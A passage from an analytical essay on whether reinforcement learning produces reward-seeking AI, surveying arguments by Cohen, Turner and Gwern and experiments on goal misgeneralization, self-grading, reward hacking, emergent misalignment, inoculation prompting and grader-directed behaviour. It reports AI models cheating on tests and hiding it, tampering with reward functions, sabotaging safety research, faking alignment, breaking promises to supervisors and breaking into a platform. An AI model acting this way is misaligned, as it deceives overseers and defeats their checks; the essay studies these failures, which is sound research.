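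$$(N-1)(0.8+0.2p)>0.8N,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p\,(N-1)>4$$

If $p$ is one half and the agent has at least 10 steps left, it should test. If $p$ is one in a billion, it needs more than four billion steps left for testing to be worthwhile. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards won't test in either case, so Cohen exempts sufficiently short-sighted agents from his conclusion.

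The argument depends most on Assumption 3, because $p$ can differ enormously between agents. In AIXI, a program 30 bits longer than another starts with about a billionth of the other's weight. Cohen thinks the assumption fails for an agent that only plays chess. "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a hypothesis that describes the Earth, a computer on it, and a chess program whose result the computer reports. An agent that works in the physical world already has to model computers and cameras, so the proximal hypothesis adds little to its model.

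One of the interviewers asked whether developers could show the agent some slips of paper in training and tell it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need a signal for this, such as a button. The proximal model would then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which is only a little longer. He would like research on whether enough such complications could make the agent disregard the proximal model.

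### Believing in a reward and wanting a result

Turner's objection applies before any of this calculation, because Cohen's agent is already trying to maximise reward and is unsure only about where the reward comes from. In policy-gradient training, reward changes the network's weights, and Turner sees no general reason why the network should adopt reward as a goal. He agrees that AIXI would kill its makers and wirehead forever, unless its reward was something like a constant, because AIXI explicitly maximises reward. But as far as he knows, AIXI is not the limit of any real system trained by reinforcement. By "limit" he means what networks become as training continues, so his claim doesn't contradict Genewein and colleagues, who call AIXI a limit in the sense that no agent can achieve a higher average score.

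Cohen thinks much of this disagreement is about wording. He would say that a chess program believes its reward comes from winning, and he takes this to mean the same as saying that it just wants to win. In his terms, Turner's robot that cares about rubbish has an enormous bias towards the distal model, so assumption 3 fails for it. He prefers this wording because it makes developers ask where such a strong bias would come from.

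The two descriptions are equivalent only if the bias is absolute. Suppose that someone accidentally leaves a slip of paper in front of the camera. An agent that maximises reward, and gives the proximal model a probability of one in a billion, has just received a reward that the distal model rules out. It will switch to the proximal model and start to guard the camera. An agent that wants the world to be good learns only that its reward is unreliable, and has no reason to change its plans. (Further training on the false reward might still change them.)

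Cohen has a better argument about agents that must learn new tasks. An agent dropped into a series of unfamiliar video games can't do well unless it can learn what counts as success from some observation, such as the score. It receives that observation through a physical process that it can interfere with. A personal assistant that worked to hear "perfect, that's great" might likewise tamper with its microphone's input.

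An agent can use an observation as evidence about its goal without having that observation as the goal. Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learner uses reward as evidence and, given the restriction on its actions, has no incentive to manipulate it. Learning on the job therefore doesn't force an agent to seek reward, but training could develop the agent's use of reward into reward-seeking. Turner allows that a broad mixture of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, because reward is common to tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets, while each skill is useful only for its own task. He adds that the same training selects equally for agents that simply do the tasks.

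### What the convergence theorems promise

Reinforcement learning has theorems that seem to settle the dispute in Cohen's favour. They state that certain algorithms arrive at a policy that earns as much reward as possible. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table with a value for every state and repeatedly updates it by

$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_a\big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma V_k(s')\,\big]$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to and $\gamma$ is a discount per step. Imagine the corridor again, with a door three steps to the right that gives a reward of 1. Six steps to the left is a control panel that lets the agent set its own reward to 10. A run ends at either one, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. After three updates, the value of the door has spread back to the middle of the corridor, which is now worth 0.81. After six, the value of the panel has arrived too. The middle is then worth about 5.9,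 and the best first step is to the left.

Turner points out that the theorems don't apply to us, because they assume far more exploration than any real agent will do. His example is a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. If the theorems did apply, our learning algorithm would eventually lead us to travel there and take it.

Value iteration found the panel because its table covered the whole corridor from the start. A learner limited to its own experience might have gone through the door so often that at each step it moves right with probability 0.95 and left with probability 0.05. If it keeps exploring forever, the theorems guarantee that it will eventually reach the panel and learn from it, but it will reach the panel before the door in only about one run in 47 million.

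*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) helps show how demanding this kind of guarantee is. It considers agents whose behaviour is certain to approach the optimum in any computable environment. Under an assumption about the true environment, such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated because it has to explore too much. AIXI lacks this guarantee. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI met a weak form of it, but Orseau disproved the conjecture in 2010. AIXI explores only when it expects to gain by it, so it can stop too soon. It might never discover that it could control its reward if its prior made that possibility improbable enough.

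Cohen's argument doesn't depend on blind exploration, however. An agent that can form the hypothesis about the camera can test it with a single slip of paper. Training can also explore by using a learned model of the world to generate situations the policy has never met. Cohen's example is sperm banks. People haven't had time to evolve behaviour suited to them, but an algorithm with even a simple model of the world could try out policies in a world that contains them. In such a model, the policy could reach the panel as easily as the door, if the model included the panel and correctly predicted the reward for touching it, even though nobody had yet done so.

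### Gwern and Turner on AlphaZero

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, accuses Turner of treating the most important methods as a footnote. In his view, researchers have long regarded learning without a model of the world as a first step, and nobody seriously expected it to produce human-level AI without planning. Another participant in the exchange noted that the most celebrated systems of the mid-2010s had a component that searched for highly rated actions, whereas developers now train leading language models mainly with variants of the policy gradient. How common planners are therefore depends partly on the year and partly on what counts as a planner. Gwern, for example, counts language models as having a model of the world even before any training by reward.

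Their sharpest disagreement is about AlphaZero, which searches ahead through continuations and uses a neural network, trained on the results of earlier games, to estimate the value of the positions where it stops. Turner says the estimate may track something that went along with reward in training, "like winning or capturing pieces or something stranger", so AlphaZero as a whole does not optimise reward. He would agree that it did if its choices came mostly from searching on the reward itself.

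Gwern replies that the network is only a cache of what the search would otherwise have to compute. For example, the network might overrate a position because it wins a queen, missing that the opponent can force checkmate four moves later. A shallow search would take the queen, but a deeper one would find the checkmate and replace the network's estimate with the true result. As the search grows, it corrects more of these errors, and in the limit it maximises the reward exactly.

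That limit is a long way off. With 30 possible moves at each of 80 turns, a chess program would have to examine more than $10^{118}$ continuations. In practice AlphaZero depends on its estimates for most of the game, which supports Turner, though every increase in search moves it in Gwern's direction. The earlier program AlphaGo was a mixture. It combined the network's estimate $v$ of a position with the result $z$ of quickly playing the game out from there, which we can write as

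$$V=(1-\lambda)\,v+\lambda z$$

When $\lambda$ is 0, the search relies entirely on what the network has learned, and when $\lambda$ is 1, it relies on the results of finished games.

Gwern and Turner also seem to mean different things by "reward". Gwern means the result of the game, while Turner lists winning among the things that merely accompany reward. Gwern mentions that Go programs of this type gave up territory when they were ahead, to make sure of winning, and took big risks when they were behind, because their search counted wins and ignored the margin. This behaviour is good evidence that the programs weren't pursuing territory, but it can't show whether they were pursuing the win or the record of it.

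AlphaZero's model of Go includes the stones and the rules but not the computer that records the result, so it would never find a plan to tamper with its reward, however long it searched. A planner with a richer model wouldn't necessarily tamper either, because it can score possible futures by its present reward function, as in the designs of Everitt and colleagues. Such a planner also searches on an explicit reward, but it gains nothing by rewriting the function.

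### When a policy network learns to follow reward

Gwern's further argument applies even to networks trained by policy gradient without built-in search. In the example, the left of two levers gives a reward more often. A simple network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever and, like the two-action policy, keeps pulling it if the developers swap the levers after training.

A network with a memory can be given the same training, with its past rewards as input and the levers swapped often. If the levers are swapped again after training, this network pulls the wrong one perhaps five times and then switches, although its weights stay the same. A number like five could arise if the good lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time, the bad one 20 per cent, and the chance that the levers have just been swapped is one in a thousand. Each failure then multiplies the odds of a swap by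 four, so the odds are 256 to 999 after four failures and 1,024 to 999 after five, which makes a swap slightly more likely than not.

The training algorithm did no planning, but it produced a network that behaves as if it were estimating which lever gives reward and acting on the estimate. Gwern concludes that we can't infer from the type of training algorithm whether the trained system will pursue reward. He says the reverse can also happen, when developers replace a planner with fixed habits to save computation.

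This shows that policy-gradient training can produce a system that follows reward. The network is still not a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because the levers offer no way to get reward without doing the task. To qualify, it would need to have a third lever that changed only the reward display, and to prefer that lever.

### Four designs on one scale

The designs in this dispute differ in how much they search when they choose an action, and in what the search adds up.

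| Design | What the search adds up | Where the reward signal could enter | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Predicted rewards | Its hypotheses include ways to control the signal | Takes control once it thinks this likely enough to pay |
| Tree search on true reward | The score of each simulated future | Only through the model its designers give it or it learns | Maximises the score, and tampers only if the model makes that pay |
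| Search with a learned evaluation | A network's estimates, plus any true results it reaches | Through the model or the estimates | Pursues what the estimates favour, errors included |
| Plain policy network | Nothing, unless it has learned to search internally | Only through what its weights have come to represent | Can't be inferred from the design |

A single product can combine several of these. Developers sometimes have a language model write many answers and then use the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. If one answer in a hundred exploits a flaw in the scoring model and gets the top score, choosing the best of 100 selects such an answer 63 per cent of the time. The system as a whole optimises the score even if the language model itself does not.

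Turner suspects the key factor is the fraction of the computation that comes from search at run time. Where the search is a separate component, developers can study this by switching it off and counting how many choices change. To learn what the search is maximising, they need situations where the candidate objectives favour different choices, such as a chess position in which the network overrates capturing a queen. Search inside a plain network is harder to isolate because there is no separate component to switch off.

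Neither measurement shows whether the system represents its own reward process. Gwern's comparison with animals suggests a test. A person who is told that their cheese has moved can go straight to it, while a mouse has to find it by trial and error. Developers can tell a trained model that its graders now reward something different and see whether it changes its behaviour before any further training. If it does, it can use information about its graders, but it may only be treating the message as a new instruction. To find out whether it seeks the reward itself, developers have to give it a case where it can do the task or get the reward, but not both.

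## What experiments on trained models show

Researchers have only recently run experiments that come close to making a system choose between the reward and the task. Earlier experiments tested the more basic question of whether a system trained on a correct reward comes to pursue what the reward was for.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When they put the coin in random places, the network still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This is the corridor example with a real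 network, and the reward rule contained no mistake.

The failure can be hard to see from the score alone, because the coin often lies on the agent's path. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

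Langosco and colleagues built three more games of this kind.

| Game | What earned reward in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | A coin, always at the right-hand end | Coin placed at random | Went to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese, always in the top right corner | Cheese placed at random | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with lines | A yellow diagonal line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem (89 per cent of runs) |
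| Keys and chests | Opening chests, when keys were scarce | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

The third game differs slightly because nothing in training distinguished the line's colour from its shape. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers intended the agent to seek lines. In the fourth, the agent kept collecting keys after it had enough for every chest, and sometimes tried to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Keys had been a means to reward, so this fits Turner's guess that agents mainly come to value things that accompanied reward.

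More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. Another paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere. In the maze, the agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training. These results support Christiano's argument that training favours whatever earns more reward, but the amount of variation needed differs from task to task, and developers have to know which substitute goal they are trying to rule out.

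The CoinRun system had two parts, a policy that chose the actions and a "critic" that estimated future reward to guide the policy's training. The critic gave high values to scenes at the end of the level whether or not they contained a coin. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin from the same reward. A planner that searched for the critic's highest estimate would have stopped at the wall.

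Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell whether a policy is pursuing a goal. The method compares how probable the policy's path would be if it were pursuing some reward function with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule. In a small grid, the method assigned a probability above 0.999 to a policy being goal-directed when it walked to the goal's old position, and about 0.07 when it had memorised its steps. This is a working version of the map $G$ from policies to goals, for a world where the only possible goals are squares on a grid. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in richer worlds, and that it is hard to say in advance which objectives are likely there.

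These experiments are good evidence that setting an objective doesn't make an agent hold it, but they provide almost no evidence about reward-seeking. The network's only input was the game's pixels, which showed neither the reward nor the training algorithm, so it had little opportunity to form a goal about reward.

### Reward within the model's reach

Language models can form such a goal because their training data includes text about reinforcement learning. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), researchers at Anthropic tried to lead the company's model Claude, in gradual steps, to modify its own reward function. Turner counts 8 such modifications in about 33,000 trials. A broader definition of tampering could multiply that count several times, but the rate would still be far below 1 per cent.

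Turner treats this as a success for his prediction. The result does show that this model was not a reward optimiser in his sense, because a reward optimiser chooses the reward *reliably*. But a model might leave its reward function alone because it doesn't want the reward, because the idea rarely occurs to it, or because other training has taught it not to touch such files, and the count doesn't distinguish between these reasons. The count also comes from a 2024 model.

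Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, put the reward within much easier reach. They first prove a small theorem in the spirit of Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Suppose one action always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$. Then

$$Q^*(s,a_w)-Q^*(s,a)\;\geq\;1-r_{\text{task}}$$

where $Q^*$ is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect after an action, $a_w$ is the manipulating action and $a$ is any honest one. If honest work earns 0.2, manipulating the signal is better by at least 0.8.

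They then used policy gradient for 500 rounds to train two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries. In the control condition, an outside measure of quality set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward.

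On summaries, the 8-billion-parameter model's reward under self-grading rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. Inflation reached 0.92 when the grade was the reward, but it was already 0.55 when the grade had no effect. If the model whose grade had no effect was about as accurate as the control, its average grade was about 0.75, so using the grade as the reward raised it by only about 0.2. Much of the remaining inflation is the ordinary overconfidence of a small model, and some of it arises because the model rewarded by its own grade stayed less accurate than the control.

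The low accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks. Under self-grading, the reward depended only on the grade, so the model gained nothing by writing good summaries and had no task reward to trade off against a high grade. Rewarding high grades made them more probable, just as rewarding "right" makes "right" more probable in the two-action policy. This supports Cotra's argument that training will make a model use an ability it already has if using it increases reward. Testing whether the models were following reward would have required rewarding *low* grades after training and checking whether the models switched before any new updates. Without that test, a fixed habit of writing a high number explains the result equally well.

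### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

Developers now often report "reward hacking", and many people have asked Turner whether this refutes his 2022 argument. He answered in a later essay that the term has covered two different things since a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. In reward optimisation, a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as a program that only returns the expected answer to each test. Turner says nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming, about which he made no prediction in that argument.

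Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they want a high reward. Turner lists four readings of a sentence like "To get higher reward, I should do X", and the wording alone doesn't show which is correct. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be repeating a pattern from its training text, in which AI systems reason about reward. It may want reward as a means to something else, or it may want reward for itself. Only the last reading would contradict Turner.

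He does think reward optimisation likelier than he did in 2022, partly because of pretraining, which he had overlooked then. He adds that models have read that clever AIs are always after reward and may come to act the part, and that it now seems easy to give a model such a priority on purpose. He still predicts that standard training won't produce a reward optimiser spontaneously, and has said what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a system that

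- chooses a higher reward signal without completing the task over completing the task without the higher signal, more than 70 per cent of the time and in varied settings;
- acquired this behaviour in ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so;
- tries to influence the reward signal itself, by tampering or by deceiving whatever assigns the reward, and doesn't merely find an unintended way to complete the task.

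The last condition makes the test strict. A model that cheated on every programming task it was ever given would not meet it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, shows why the distinction matters. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested it on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the testing software, obtained solutions it was not supposed to see, and tried to conceal what it had done. METR's estimate of the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring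 Rules*).

Hidden solutions would help a model whether it wanted to finish the task, please whoever set it or satisfy a grader. METR's test was also not a training run, so the cheating earned no literal reward, although the model may not have known that. In August 2026, METR judged that OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation seemed to be driven mainly by interest in how they were being scored. This is closer to a concern with reward, but knowing how a test is scored helps a model that needs a high score for any reason, so neither finding shows what the models wanted.

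### The same reward under a different prompt

Researchers can learn more by changing one thing in training and seeing what else changes, since observing a finished model more closely won't separate these motives if they lead to the same actions. The most striking results of this kind come from changing the prompt while keeping the reward the same.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that could be passed by cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, report that these models went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct. The most reliable remedy Anthropic tried was inoculation prompting,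 which adds a sentence to the training prompt that presents cheating as acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but the misconduct didn't spread.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect and hinted in the prompt at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. They scored misalignment as the average of ten measures, including whether the model would frame a colleague for a crime or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. The five ordinary runs in which the model learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. In other runs, the prompt also included the statement "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Those models cheated too, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

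In the notation $T(O,D)$, the two groups had the same reward rule $O$ and differed by a sentence or two in $D$. This is hard to reconcile with any account on which the reward alone fixes the resulting goal. Someone who thinks specification is the hard part could reply that the instruction is also part of the specification. Without the added sentence, training rewarded the model for doing what its developers evidently didn't want, and with it, the reward and the instruction agreed. This is a fair description of the training, but neither specification contained anything about blackmail or framing colleagues. To predict those behaviors, developers need to know what cheating is associated with inside the network.

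Jose and Stastny's other experiment shows how hard this is to know. They tried to deliver the same message in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking, held to this under argument and approved more of its own cheating. Then they trained it by reward. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every one of the five ordinary runs. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, so the probability of so complete a separation by chance is 1 in 126, or 0.008. The model's stated opinion of cheating was no guide to what learning to cheat would do to it. (They worked with one model and one set of tasks, and say that far more documents might have had a different effect.)

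The technique also works when models learn from examples instead of rewards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model only on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model cheated less on ordinary prompts afterwards. With two of the four prompts they tried, it wrote correct programs more often than before training. Instructions unrelated to cheating were much less effective.

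Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that most strongly elicited the bad behaviour before training usually inoculated best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The two-action policy suggests a reason. An update that reinforces an action is proportional to one minus the probability the policy already gave it. If the model would cheat half the time under an ordinary prompt, this factor is 0.5. A prompt that asks for cheating and raises the probability to 0.9 reduces the factor to 0.1, so training changes the weights a fifth as much. However, the method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" in the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made it much less effective.

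Inoculation seems to confine bad behaviour to certain prompts more than it prevents it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models trained by reward with an inoculation prompt cheated nearly 100 per cent of the time with the prompt and almost never without it. They had learned to cheat when the prompt invited it. The danger is that other prompts will also trigger the bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models that had learned to write insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still misbehaved under some harmless system prompts. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work in which sentences similar in form to the inoculation prompt triggered misconduct even when they meant the opposite.

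It is also unclear how well the method works in reinforcement learning. The same paper describes the protection there as only partial, and cites an argument that any fixed training prompt would produce some of the apparent benefit. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempt at the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce Anthropic's study. A reader pointed out that the models trained with a "please hack" prompt were on average the most misaligned. Golechha and colleagues replied that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much. Anthropic has nonetheless used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

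Mikulik wondered whether developers might find a reward that produces the right goal without expressing that goal. Inoculation is a partial step towards this, because models trained with it behave better even when the reward favours cheating. However, it produces a habit tied to a context, and nobody has shown that it produces a goal.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

None of these studies tests whether a model is trying to satisfy whatever assigns its reward. Telling a model that its grading has changed isn't enough to find out, because the model may read the message as an instruction or recognise it as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, uses a method that avoids both problems.

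The researchers change the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that state what the grader prefers but never show an AI acting on those preferences. A first version failed because models deliberately trained to please OpenAI's leadership also adopted preferences that documents attributed to European law, reasoning that the leadership must want to obey the law. A model told only what the grader likes could similarly infer that users like it.

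Højmark and colleagues therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a certain feature, such as double quotation marks in code, while the developer prefers the alternative. Another copy learns the reverse. If the feature appears in a share $p$ of the first copy's programs and a share $q$ of the second's, the measure is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

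A positive number means the model sides with the grader. An agent that wants what its developers want should side with the developer, even if the grader and developer always agreed during training.

The experiment tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at four stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at ability and included no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whichever authority the grader was set against. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the others.

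The most telling experiment tests honesty instead of coding style. To finish a programming task, the model must use a certain tool, but it can get access to that tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One set of documents says that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set says the reverse.

| Stage of o3's training | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
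|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

In the first of these conditions, the late model broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to lie. Believing that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect, making the model keep its word even though it had also read that the leadership wanted the task done. The model showed the same pattern in a second test, which tempted it to falsify reports to a regulator.

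Training that rewards cheating strengthens a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, supplied two open models that had learned to edit the tests they were supposed to pass. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift on one feature of style rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests.

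These results are evidence against the view that training by reward produces only habits, or only goals about the task. At least one production run made a model more responsive to its beliefs about the grader, as Christiano predicted. The results also fit the view that goals depend on the details of training, since the two models from Redwood differed so much. They support an argument from AIXI less, because AIXI pursues reward from its first cycle and would show no trend to measure.

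The method has weaknesses, most of which Højmark and colleagues point out. They tested it on models they had trained to please one authority, and it usually identified the right authority. But a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations, which they attribute to weak training and the model's existing leaning. Absolute scores should therefore be treated cautiously, though a constant bias can't explain a rise between two stages of training. The evidence of a rise comes from a single run of one family of models, on short tasks. They also had to adjust the documents a good deal before the method worked reliably.

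Other evidence suggests that models besides o3 also represent their graders. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of awareness of grading in Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

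Whether the late version of o3 is a reward optimiser depends on the definition. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually gave up the task to get the grader's approval. This behaviour comes close to the choice Turner described in 2022, but it doesn't pass his later test, because the model did what the grader was said to reward and didn't try to change the reward or deceive the grader about it. The agent that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne warn of would tamper with how its reward is measured.

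The experiment also can't distinguish between the last two of Turner's four readings. A model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to avoid being retrained would both follow the grader, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. The two models would behave differently if they believed that no grader was watching or could still affect them, but the experiment didn't test this, because its documents always described a grader with preferences.
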